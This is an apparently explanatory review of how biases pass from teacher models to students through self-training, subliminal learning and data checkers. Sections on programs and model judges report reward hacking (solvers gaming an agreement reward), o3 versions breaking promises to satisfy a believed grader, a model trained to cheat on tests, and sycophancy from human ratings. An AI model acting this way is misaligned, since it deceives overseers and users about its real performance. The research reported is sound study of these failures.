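Suppose a teacher model sorts 1,000 biographies into nurses and physicians and gets 200 wrong. If the errors are random, about 80% of the labels are right for every kind of biography, and a student that learns the most common label for each kind makes no errors. But if the 200 errors come from labeling every male nurse a physician, the student learns the same mistake, because "physician" is the most common label for male nurses. The teacher is 80% accurate in both cases, so you can't tell from its accuracy which kind of error it makes.

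Many biases fall between these extremes. This student corrects random errors about male nurses only if more than half of the labels on their biographies are right, the same threshold as in Amin and colleagues' work. Group size also matters, because random errors cancel out only over many examples. If each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, the most common label is wrong about 1% of the time for a kind of biography with 11 examples, and about 10% of the time for one with three.

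### When self-training corrects errors

Something has to make a neural network overrule a wrong label, since it does not sort its data into kinds and count the labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) studied students that fit a teacher's labels while also learning to give the same answer when an example changes slightly. Two examples are neighbours if small changes can make them alike. If an example has a wrong label and its neighbours have correct ones, the labels conflict, and the student can fit the data better by ignoring the wrong label.

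Their theorem has two main conditions. The teacher must mislabel less than a third of each class, and mislabelled examples must have plenty of neighbours in their own class. More precisely, any set that makes up no more of its class than the teacher's highest error rate must become more than three times as large when its neighbours are included. The best student then satisfies

student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × teacher's error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ.

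Here c is either the factor by which such sets grow or 1 divided by the teacher's highest error rate in any class, whichever is smaller. The last term covers the small share of examples, μ, for which a slight change would alter the correct answer. For example, if c is 7, μ is negligible, and the teacher mislabels 10% of each class, then the student's error is at most 3.3%.

The theorem does not require the errors to be random. Suppose men are 10% of the nurses and the teacher labels all of these men as physicians. A student could still correct this if the men's biographies had enough neighbours among the women's. Treating a pronoun swap as a small change would create some of these neighbours, much as consistency training teaches a model to ignore a cue. But a swap adds only one neighbour for each man's biography, which doubles the set. The rest would have to come from other permitted changes,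 such as rewording.

Wei, Shen and their co-authors offer evidence that images can meet the condition. They searched everything an image generator could produce and found correctly classified neighbours for typical misclassified images. In a training set of 100,000 generated images, the nearest neighbours were much further away. The argument therefore relies on the network generalising between the examples it sees, and it has less to generalise from when a group has few examples.

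### Dropping a misleading feature

Self-training can reduce a bias learned from labelled data if the unlabelled data lacks it. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, trained a network to recognise gender from photographs of celebrities in which hair colour always matched gender. They then trained it further on its own predictions for unlabelled photographs in which hair colour and gender were unrelated. Its accuracy on such photographs rose from 81% to 88%. In a similar test with coloured digits, where colour matched the digit in 95% of the labelled examples, accuracy rose from 82% to 91%.

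The method rewards confident predictions without identifying which feature is misleading. It uses the loss e^(−|s|), where the sign of the score s gives the answer and its size gives the confidence. Suppose the shape of a digit contributes 2 to the score, while its colour adds or subtracts 1 equally often. The scores are then 3 and 1, with an average loss of 0.21. Without the colour, the score is always 2 and the loss is 0.14, so training reduces the weight on colour.

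If the network has learned nothing about shape, however, self-training makes it rely on colour more. Using colour alone gives scores of 1 and −1 and a loss of 0.37, whereas ignoring colour would give a score of 0 and a loss of 1. This may explain why, when Chen and colleagues raised the match between colour and digit from 95% to 97%, self-training reduced the model's accuracy on the new data from an already low 72% to 67%.

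Even a first model with good average accuracy can become more biased through further training. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which the first model is already right and very confident about most examples, so these barely affect further training. A small group of uncertain examples then pushes the model towards the misleading feature. Examples from a minority group that are hard for the model to classify could have this effect.

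Self-training can remove a bias only if the misleading feature is unrelated to the correct label in the new data, and social biases often don't meet this requirement. If 90% of nurses are women in both the labelled and unlabelled biographies, nothing in self-training would push the model to stop using gender as a clue to occupation. A developer would first have to break the link between gender and occupation in the data, for example with counterfactual augmentation.

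### Confirmation bias

When a model trains on its own wrong predictions, it can become more confident in them and harder to correct, which researchers call confirmation bias. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) measured it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They kept the true labels of 500 or 4,000 images and let the network label the rest, updating those labels after each pass through the data.

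They tried two remedies. The first put at least 16 images with true labels in every batch of 100. Only 500 images had true labels, so a random batch would contain about one. The second, called mixup, trains the network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, which discourages extreme confidence. The table shows the share of images the network then misclassified.

| Training method | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
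|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 true labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

In a separate test, networks trained only on the true labels had error rates of about 44% with 500 labels and 19% with 4,000. The set-ups differ slightly, but self-training without the remedies seems to have helped the better starting model and harmed the worse one. This roughly matches the theory, since 44% is above the limit of one third and 19% is below it.

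With a different type of network and 500 labels, the combination still left an error rate of 29.5% until Arazo and colleagues added two further techniques. The remedies also need care when applied to social bias. Arazo and colleagues' training penalised the network if it did not predict the ten classes about equally often. This suited CIFAR-10, where the classes are equally common, but in a model that predicts occupations it would introduce an error if some occupations were much more common than others.

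### Weak teachers and strong students

A student may also correct its teacher because it knows more to begin with. Burns and colleagues' *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of the much weaker GPT-2. They measured the "performance gap recovered",

(student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score),

where the ceiling is the score of the strong model when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

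On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between its weaker teacher and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Rewarding it for confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. It recovered much less when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. These models are long out of date, and the gain from confidence has been hard to extend. EleutherAI, a research group, tried several changes to the method in a follow-up and found that only a confidence reward showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

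The measure also doesn't show which errors remain. Suppose a teacher is wrong on 20% of cases, half scattered at random and half involving male nurses, and the ceiling is 100% accuracy. A student that corrects only the scattered errors recovers half of the gap but inherits the entire bias.

A strong student can override a teacher's label that conflicts with what it learned in pre-training, but a label that reflects a stereotype may not conflict, because teacher and student have usually learned from similar text. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) makes the related theoretical point that mixing the student's earlier data with the teacher's labels generally does not recover the right answer if both are biased, however much data there is.

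*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) later found that a strong student can end up worse than its weak teacher when the data differs from what the teacher was trained on. It proposes using several weak teachers and having the student learn how much weight to give each. The student typically gave the most weight to the best teacher, without information about which one was best.

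Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied groups of unequal size. Let a be the minority's share of the teacher's labelled data, b its share of the unlabelled data on which the student trains, and t its share of the test. In the simplest case of their theory, where the student has plenty of data and the two models represent group membership in unrelated ways, the student's advantage over the teacher is proportional to

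(p − 1) + s [(t − a)² − (b − a)²].

Here, s measures how different the two groups look to the teacher, and p (at least 2) measures how much the teacher's representation mixes group membership with the task.

Suppose the teacher's labelled data was 5% minority and the test is half minority. If the student's data is also 5% minority, the bracket is 0.20, so the student gains more the further apart the groups are. If the student's data is balanced, the bracket is zero and this part of the gain disappears. If the teacher's data is instead 40% minority (a) and the student's is 10% (b), the bracket is −0.08 on the same test, and the student does worse than the teacher once s exceeds 12.5(p − 1).

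Balanced data can help a student less than skewed data because a teacher labels least reliably the groups that were rare in its own training, so adding more examples of those groups adds more unreliable labels. Experiments with five image models and four datasets agreed with the theory. One dataset contained photographs of faces in which age was linked to gender, with only 0.5% of the original examples breaking the pattern. Students improved less with balanced unlabelled images than with skewed ones when the teacher had learned from skewed data, but a larger minority share in the student's images helped when the teacher had learned from balanced data. Generating more examples of a missing group may therefore achieve little if a biased teacher then labels them.

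Liu and colleagues also proposed a remedy that needs no information about groups. After the first round of training, the student trains again on the examples it is most confident about, with a loss that gives less weight to labels to which the student assigns low probability. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. Accuracy for the worst-off group rose by a relative 21% on photographs of birds, but by only 4% on the faces. When the teacher was skewed and the student's data balanced, part of the benefit came from discarding minority examples more often than others. This can raise accuracy for every group in the test, but a developer who wanted the model to learn more about the minority would have to find better labels for the minority examples.

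*Trust Functions* (2026) extends label selection by training a network to predict, from a model's internal activations, which of the teacher's labels are correct. The paper describes confidently wrong labels as especially damaging when the data shifts. Stereotypes may produce many such labels, since a teacher that has rarely seen a male nurse would probably label a man in a hospital as a physician with high confidence.

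### Traits that pass through unrelated data

So far, the teacher's errors have been visible in its labels. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's preference from data with no apparent connection to that preference. They called this subliminal learning. *Nature* published their study in 2026.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The teacher is told to love a particular animal and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter deletes any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. The student starts as the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers, and is then asked questions such as what its favourite animal is. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in up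 to 50.4% after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher.

Cloud and his co-authors offered a theorem that explains part of this. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, and the teacher then changes by a small amount Δ. To first order, its outputs on the number task change by JΔ, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each parameter. A student that takes one small step to match those outputs, using squared error, changes by

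η Jᵀ J Δ,

where η is the step size. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's change has no effect on the numbers at all.

A model with two parameters, x and y, shows how training on a teacher's numbers can transfer a preference. Both parameters start at zero. The model's number output is x + y, and its liking for cats is x. If the teacher's x rises to 1, its number output also rises to 1. The student matches that output by raising x and y to 0.5 each, so it acquires half of the teacher's liking for cats without training on any text about cats. If the student were a different model whose number output was y − x, matching the teacher's output would lower x, and the student would like cats less.

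The guarantee covers only one training step near the shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that later steps need not stay aligned with the teacher's change, and that the student may recover a smaller fraction of that change when it is larger. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) gives evidence that the alignment can last over many steps in networks trained on handwritten digits.

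The theorem also implies that a teacher transmits nothing to a student when both are the same unmodified model, because Δ is then zero. Subliminal learning can pass on a bias that the teacher acquired after the two models diverged, for example during fine-tuning, but it does not explain why a model's existing stereotype would grow when the model trains on its own output.

### How general is the effect?

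Replications disagree about when subliminal learning occurs. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that freezes a model and trains a small set of added parameters. The effect was strongest when this set was of intermediate size, and it vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers mentioned them in only 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard opening instruction used in training.

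Some traits do not transfer from teacher to student. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher to prefer a particular animal, then trained a student on numbers the teacher wrote. They found that the instruction mostly shifts the teacher's internal activations in a single direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. When they removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference reached the student. For four of 16 animals, adding the direction to the model produced no preference, and students did not acquire one from the numbers either. They also argued that the effect does not pass between different models, because each represents concepts in its own way.

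The largest recent replication contradicts parts of both studies. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer both when they trained the whole model and between different models. They compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers. The table gives their results for Pythia, a family of small open models, and for pairs of Pythia with another family, OLMo. The rise is how much the probability of naming the target animal increased among students that scored higher than every control.

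| Student compared with teacher | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different order of data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer can therefore occur without a shared starting point, but a shared starting point makes it far stronger. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that had also damaged the student's general language ability, so transfer between different models may be weaker in practice.

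Tang and colleagues also found that number frequencies alone can transmit part of the preference. They replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers, drawing each number as often as the teacher had started a list with it. These random lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo. A student can therefore inherit a bias from how often its teacher chooses each item, even if every item looks harmless.

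### Why filtering may not be enough

Deleting every generated example that expresses a bias may not keep a student model from inheriting it, because in subliminal learning the signal can be spread across examples that are individually innocuous. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), biased teachers paraphrased ordinary text and the researchers kept only faithful paraphrases. The students' preference for dolphins still rose by 19.1 percentage points, and by 18.1 points even when the text contradicted that preference. The paper suggests recording which model produced the data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits.

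Testing for one trait may also miss others. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tracked student models' preferences for 30 animals, 30 cities and 30 colours. It found that their preferences for things similar to the teacher's favourite often increased, sometimes more than their preference for the favourite itself. If social biases transfer in the same way, a teacher with a bias about nurses could pass on a bias about midwives.

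Most of this evidence concerns invented preferences that researchers deliberately made strong. There is less evidence on social bias, but Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* that models scored higher on a standard test of social stereotypes after training on filtered text from deliberately biased teachers. Filtering still removes the visible part of a bias, which may well be the larger part in ordinary data. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that using a teacher from a different model family would weaken what remains, although that teacher will have its own biases.

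### Are social biases random or systematic?

Evidence suggests that social biases are at least partly systematic. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that a classifier's errors on biographies closely followed the gender balance of each occupation, which random errors would not do. But the size of a gap between groups does not show whether a student will inherit it. Suppose a teacher recognises every female nurse but mislabels 30% of male nurses, a gap of 30 points. A student can correct these errors if they are scattered randomly among the men, but will probably copy them if they fall on the men whose biographies mention surgery.

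Researchers could test whether the teacher's errors are random or follow a pattern by training a separate model to predict, from the text alone, which male nurses the teacher gets wrong. If that model did no better than chance on new biographies, the errors would be close to random, as far as it could detect. If it predicted them well, a student could learn the same pattern. Comparing several teachers would also help, since teachers that share a stereotype should get the same people wrong more often than they would if their errors were random.

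Researchers could settle the question by training students on the teacher's labels and counting how many of its errors the students correct for each occupation and gender. A control group would learn from labels with the same number of errors for each occupation and gender, but placed at random. If the control students corrected most errors about male nurses and the other students did not, the cause would be the pattern of the teacher's errors rather than their number. Repeating the test with students from another model family would show how much the result depends on stereotypes that teacher and student already share. *Bias in Bios* would suit this experiment because its occupations come from the biographies themselves, so researchers can tell a corrected error from a new one.

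## Who or what checks the generated data

A student model tends to copy its teacher's systematic errors, but it trains only on the labels that reach it. Developers often put a checker between the two to accept, reject or score each generated example. The checker may be a program, a proof checker, a person or another model. Some researchers think checking provides the grounding that is otherwise missing. Others warn that the checker has its own biases, which the next model will learn.

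### Selection changes the mixture

A checker that rejects examples does not add anything to the data. It only changes how common each kind of example is. Let pₜ(x) be the share of kind x in a model's output and a(x) the fraction of that kind which the checker accepts. If the next model learns the accepted data exactly, its output has the shares

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) a(x) / Σ pₜ(x′) a(x′),

where the sum runs over all kinds.

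Suppose a model writes 1,000 biographies of nurses, 700 about women and 300 about men, and the checker accepts half of those about women and a quarter of those about men. It keeps 350 biographies of women and 75 of men, so the share of women rises from 70% to 82%. Accepting one kind of biography twice as often as the other doubles its odds in every round. The table shows the share of women over four rounds for three checkers.

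| Round | Accepts women's biographies twice as often | No preference | Accepts men's biographies twice as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 82% | 70% | 54% |
| 2 | 90% | 70% | 37% |
| 3 | 95% | 70% | 23% |
| 4 | 97% | 70% | 13% |

Unlike low-temperature sampling, a checker can favour a minority and so reverse a skew. But a checker with a fixed preference keeps shifting the share after it reaches the target. The third checker brings the share close to an equal split in one round, then pushes it past that point in later rounds.

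Adding real data limits the effect but doesn't remove it. If 70% of the real data is about women and half of each round's training data is real, the share about women settles at 79% with the first checker. If only a tenth of the training data is real, it settles at 94%.

### When an imperfect checker is good enough

The same arithmetic explains how a mediocre checker can rescue poor data. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied a classifier that learns from labels a model generated. Let p be the share of wrong labels, φ the probability that the checker keeps a right one and ψ the probability that it keeps a wrong one. Right labels are in the majority after selection if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, or equivalently if p is below

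p\* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

Feng and her co-authors studied simple classifiers with two classes and unlimited data. They proved that the trained classifier is as accurate as possible when the share of wrong labels is below this threshold, and learns the exact opposite of the truth when the share is above it. With no checking, ψ equals φ and the threshold is one half, the same turning point that Amin and colleagues found. A checker that keeps right labels twice as often as wrong ones raises the threshold to two thirds. Such a checker could make a dataset with 60% wrong labels usable, since 57% of the labels it keeps would be right.

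They tested this on a small network that predicts the eigenvalues of a matrix, which are numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space. The network could often produce a good answer without being able to pick it out. Its first answer was within 1% of the truth for 20% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60% of matrices, but the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate for only 19%.

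A new network trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the network that generated them, which had learned from only 200,000 examples. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. The new network overtook the generator once p\* reached about 0.65, which in this experiment means a checker that accepted every right answer and about 54% of the wrong ones.

The theory assumes that a checker is equally reliable on all the data, but a biased checker is not. Suppose 10% of the nurses in a dataset are men, and the generating model mislabels 40% of the men and 5% of the women as physicians. For women, the checker keeps right labels at twice the rate of wrong ones. For men, it has the same bias as the generating model and keeps "physician" at twice the rate of "nurse". The share of right labels among the men then falls from 60% to 43%, so a student model that could have learned to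 recognise male nurses from the unchecked data learns the error instead. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the checker was working, because it rises from 91.5% to 93.4%.

A more capable model is not necessarily a better checker. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 to summarise news articles and tested several methods of choosing which of its summaries to train on. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but choosing the Llama-2 summaries that were most predictable to Llama-3 worked about as well as choosing at random. Choosing those most predictable to Llama-2 itself worked better. The researchers suggest that this method selected summaries that were easy to learn from, and they note that the extra articles also added new information. The best method chose the summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Training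 on the top eighth gave a better model than training on all the human summaries, but this method only works if those summaries are available.

### Where repeated selection leads

Image generators such as Midjourney offer a user several versions of a picture, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only pictures that users picked. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each new model trains on such choices. They assume that a user who sees K versions picks version x with probability proportional to e^{r(x)}, where the reward r(x) measures how much the user likes that version.

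When K is large, this is the reweighting formula with e^r(x) in place of the acceptance rate. A smaller K weakens the effect. If users prefer one kind of picture to another, so that its e^r(x) is twice as large, and that kind starts at 70% of the pictures, choosing from four versions raises its share to 80%, compared with 82% when K is large. The effects multiply over many rounds. Ferbach et al. proved that the model converges to the highest-reward outputs among those the first model could produce.

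Their experiments with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, show that a preference can change how often a class appears even if it isn't based on class. In each round the model generated 50,000 images, and a simulated user kept 2,500. When the reward was the probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the output became almost entirely aeroplanes. The researchers then rewarded images that a classifier could identify confidently, whatever the class. The shares of the ten classes still drifted further apart each round, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A quality filter that favours fluent or typical biographies could shift the balance between groups in the same way.

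When two thirds of the training data was real, the class shares stayed roughly equal and the reward rose only for a while. The paper also proves a limit on how far the loop can drift from the real data, but the proof requires curated images to make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of versions users choose from (less than a quarter if they choose from four).

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies linear regression with a checker whose weights, θ_c, differ from the true weights, θ\*. The checker accepts an example if it is close enough to what θ_c would predict. Checking helps at first because it removes examples that random error has pushed far off. If each round uses more data than the last, the model's weights then converge to θ_c. A stricter checker makes them converge faster, but still to θ_c.

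For example, suppose the target is an equal split, a model writes about women 70% of the time, and a checker uses 60% as the right share. If each round halves the distance to the checker's figure, the share falls to 65%, then 62.5%, and approaches 60%. The error therefore drops from 20 points and levels off at 10. If the model had started at 55%, its error would have grown from 5 points to 10. This resembles the view that bias settles at a fixed level, except that the checker sets the level.

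Yi and her colleagues found that real networks also improved early and then plateaued. They trained a generator of handwritten digits on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on those of its own outputs that a second network, the checker, scored highest. Its final score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, was 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. But the checker had learned from those 60,000 images, so information from the real data still reached the generator through the checker. With checkers trained on fewer images, quality levelled off early or declined.

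A checker does more damage when it has data on only part of the population. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* considers hospitals or banks that cannot share their records, so each compares generated data with its own. A hospital that treats few children may reject accurate generated records of sick children because they resemble nothing in its files. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that accumulating data prevents collapse when nobody selects it. The paper proves that this protection fails when a checker keeps only the examples closest to a fixed ideal. Diversity then shrinks towards zero as a power law in the number of rounds, quickly at first and then more slowly.

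In the paper's experiments, ten simulated institutions held unevenly distributed sets of images, and a filter kept a quarter of the generated images each round. After ten rounds, two of three existing filters produced worse images than random selection on two collections of everyday photographs. On one of these, CIFAR-10, their error scores were 115 and 116, compared with 106 for random selection. On faces, all three filters did better than random selection, perhaps because faces are similar enough for a partial reference to be useful. Using a reference that the institutions built together, without exchanging their original images, lowered the CIFAR-10 score to 71. These loops used the real images only for checking, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when a developer also trains on real data.

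### Programs

Programs leave the least room for opinion of any checker. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separates two jobs that a program can do in self-play. It can decide which tasks enter the training data, or it can supply the reward for solving them.

The set-up follows Absolute Zero, in which one language model, here Qwen3-4B-Base, both proposes and solves tasks. Each task is to predict what a short Python program will print. A filter keeps a program only if it runs and prints the same output on two runs. The solver's reward is either grounded in the true output or based on agreement. For the agreement reward, the model answers each task 16 times, and the reward for each answer is the share of the 16 that match it, whether or not the answer is correct. The proposer's reward is higher for harder tasks, and difficulty depends on either the true output or the output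 the proposer claimed.

Pu and her colleagues repeated the experiment with a tiny artificial language in which every accepted program outputs exactly one whole number. The table gives the accuracy after training for all seven configurations. The model started at about 14% on Python and 53% on the artificial language.

| Gate | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python | Artificial language |
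|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Its own claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Its own claim | True output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

On Python, all three models with the gate improved greatly, including two whose solvers never received a reward based on the truth, while all four models without it ended below 1%.

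Solvers rewarded for agreement failed because they could earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer 16 times, whether or not it was correct. Without the gate, they learned to do this within about 200 training steps, and their reward approached its maximum while their accuracy approached zero. Solvers rewarded for the true output failed because the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on things such as random ordering, so the "true" output was partly arbitrary and the reward carried little information.

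The results in the artificial language support this explanation because the language rules out arbitrary outputs. Without the gate, solvers with a grounded reward stayed near their starting accuracy, while those rewarded for agreement got worse. The gains with the gate are less certain because each score comes from 150 test problems, and a rise of 7 to 10 points in a single run could be due to chance.

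Grounding one part of a system can speed up a failure in another part. Surprisingly, when the solver was rewarded for agreement among its own answers and there was no gate, a proposer with access to the true outputs made the model collapse faster. Pu and her colleagues think that such a proposer writes cleaner tasks, on which the solver's answers agree more easily.

They also made the gate leak, admitting a fraction of the tasks it should have rejected. These models had no grounded reward at all.

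| Invalid tasks admitted | Accuracy on Python |
|---|---|
| None | 67.4% |
| 5% | 66.8% |
| 20% | 65.1% |
| 40% | 0.4% |

The problem showed up in the training records before it showed up in test accuracy. With a 5% leak, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks grew from 16 points to 44, although test accuracy hardly changed. The problem took longer to show up in the average over a broader mixture of tests. With a 40% leak, that average was still slightly above its starting level, even though performance had collapsed on the task the model was practising.

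Opening the gate slightly after 150 strict steps also hurt performance. By step 500 the model scored 48%, compared with 69% for one with a strict gate throughout. This is hard to reconcile with the good performance of the model that had a 5% leak from the start, so results may vary a good deal from run to run.

Pu and colleagues cite a study by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye in which a checker that was wrong up to 15% of the time still gave most of the benefit of a perfect one. That study used fixed tasks, whereas in self-play a bad task that passes the check also influences which tasks the model proposes next.

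The gate worked without grading the solver's answers because it guaranteed that every question had a definite answer, which many questions about people lack. If a sentence mentions a nurse without indicating gender, and the model writes "she" in 12 of 16 attempts, an agreement reward is three times as large for "she" as for "he". Running the sentence through a program will not show that either word is wrong.

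### Proof checkers

A proof checker comes close to the ideal case in which ψ is zero. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how AlphaProof, the mathematics system that Silver and Sutton use as an example, learned from checked proofs. DeepMind published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025.

A version of the Gemini language model first translated about a million problems from ordinary language into the formal language of Lean, the system that checks AlphaProof's proofs. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or disproof of each statement, and only the proofs and disproofs that Lean verified went back into its training. During the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof also trained on its own variations of the contest problems. It solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a companion system for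 geometry solved a fourth.

Lean checks the proof, but not whether the translation matches the original problem. A bad translation does little harm in training, because the system can still prove or disprove the formal statement. A mistranslation would matter in the contest itself, where people translated the problems by hand.

Even a checker that never accepts an error can change the mix of training data by leaving out what the generator does badly. If a system proves 60% of the algebra problems it attempts and 20% of the combinatorics problems, equal numbers of attempts produce three times as many accepted proofs in algebra as in combinatorics. The two problems that DeepMind's systems failed to solve were both in combinatorics, though that may have other causes. A system can counteract the imbalance by spending more effort on the problems it often fails.

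### Models as judges

Developers often use a language model to judge essays, advice and other text that no program can mark. A known problem is self-preference, where a judge favours its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested models that both answered medical questions and ranked the answers. It compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the rank other judges gave the same answer, since a judge's own answer may really be the best. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the other judges did.

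The names were hidden from the judges, which is the usual safeguard. When the researchers revealed them, the effect became about 8% smaller instead of larger. Removing the written marking criteria did not weaken it. The researchers conclude that the models favour the kind of answer they produce themselves, and not because they recognise the author. If so, using such a judge to choose training data from several models would shift the mixture towards the judge's own style and any biases that come with it.

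In a self-rewarding loop, a model writes several answers, scores them itself and trains to produce more like the ones it scored highest. This process adds no information beyond what the model learned before the loop began. Pu and colleagues describe instability as pervasive in such systems. They cite an analysis by He, Zuo and colleagues, who argue that a model can learn from its own confidence when its confident answers tend to be right, and fails when they do not. Learning from confidence is likely to fail with stereotypes, since the model may be most confident about the people it gets wrong.

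*Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries to make these loops more stable, and names bias amplification as a weakness of earlier self-training. In its method, the current model works with and competes against saved earlier versions of itself, and the training adjusts how much weight each version and each answer receives. The method outperformed existing ones on several benchmarks without further human supervision. The earlier versions may well prevent sudden swings, but they all descend from the same model, so the whole team would share any bias that model had.

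A model can also learn something more general than which answers its grader accepts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether training makes a model act on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to see in ordinary use because a model trying to satisfy its users behaves the same as one trying to satisfy its grader whenever the same response would satisfy both.

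The researchers therefore made the grader's preferences conflict with those of OpenAI's leadership. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking a promise.

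| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the copies grew from 16 points to 78. The team also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly favoured the grader over users or leadership, though the trend was stronger on some tests than others. In a separate experiment, training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised the average shift in the grader's favour from 33 points to 86.

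None of this measured social bias, and the beliefs were artificial, but the result suggests a second way a judge's bias could spread. A model that has learned to work out what graders reward may treat men and women equally in an obvious fairness test and differently when the context suggests another kind of grader. This bias would be harder to find than one the model had merely absorbed from the judge, which would show everywhere.

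### People as judges

People supply information that no model has, including whether advice helped them. Training on their ratings can also make a model sycophantic, even if their preference for agreement is weak. Suppose that, 55% of the time, a rater comparing two equally good answers picks the one that agrees with them. In Ferbach and colleagues' mathematical model, when there are many answers to choose from, that preference multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by 55/45, or about 1.22, in each round. If half of the answers agree at first, 55% do after one round and 88% after ten.

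Developers usually train on human feedback with a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Ferbach and his co-authors found that t rounds of curation, again with many options, have the same effect as such training with a penalty of strength 1/t. Each extra round therefore weakens the effective penalty without anyone deciding to weaken it.

The raters' backgrounds also matter. According to the documentation for Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a set of rated AI-generated images, the raters were not diverse and came mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. A reward model trained on those ratings then helped select images for LAION-Aesthetics, a larger collection, so a small group's taste can affect the selection of many images its members never saw.

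Two other papers consider what happens when raters are dishonest or their tastes change. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), some of the choices come from an attacker who wants to mislead the model, and adding a limited amount of real data does not prevent the damage. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets people's preferences change in response to what the model shows them. The model's outputs and people's preferences can then shift together and become less diverse. People surveyed would still say they were satisfied, because their standards would have shifted too. The paper proposes steering both the model and the preferences by choosing which reference data to mix in and how much, and reports that this worked with small image generators and GPT-2.

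### What could check a social bias

Yi and colleagues acknowledge that a single true model of language may not exist. Similarly, someone has to choose a target, such as the makeup of the workforce or an equal split, before anything can check generated data for social bias.

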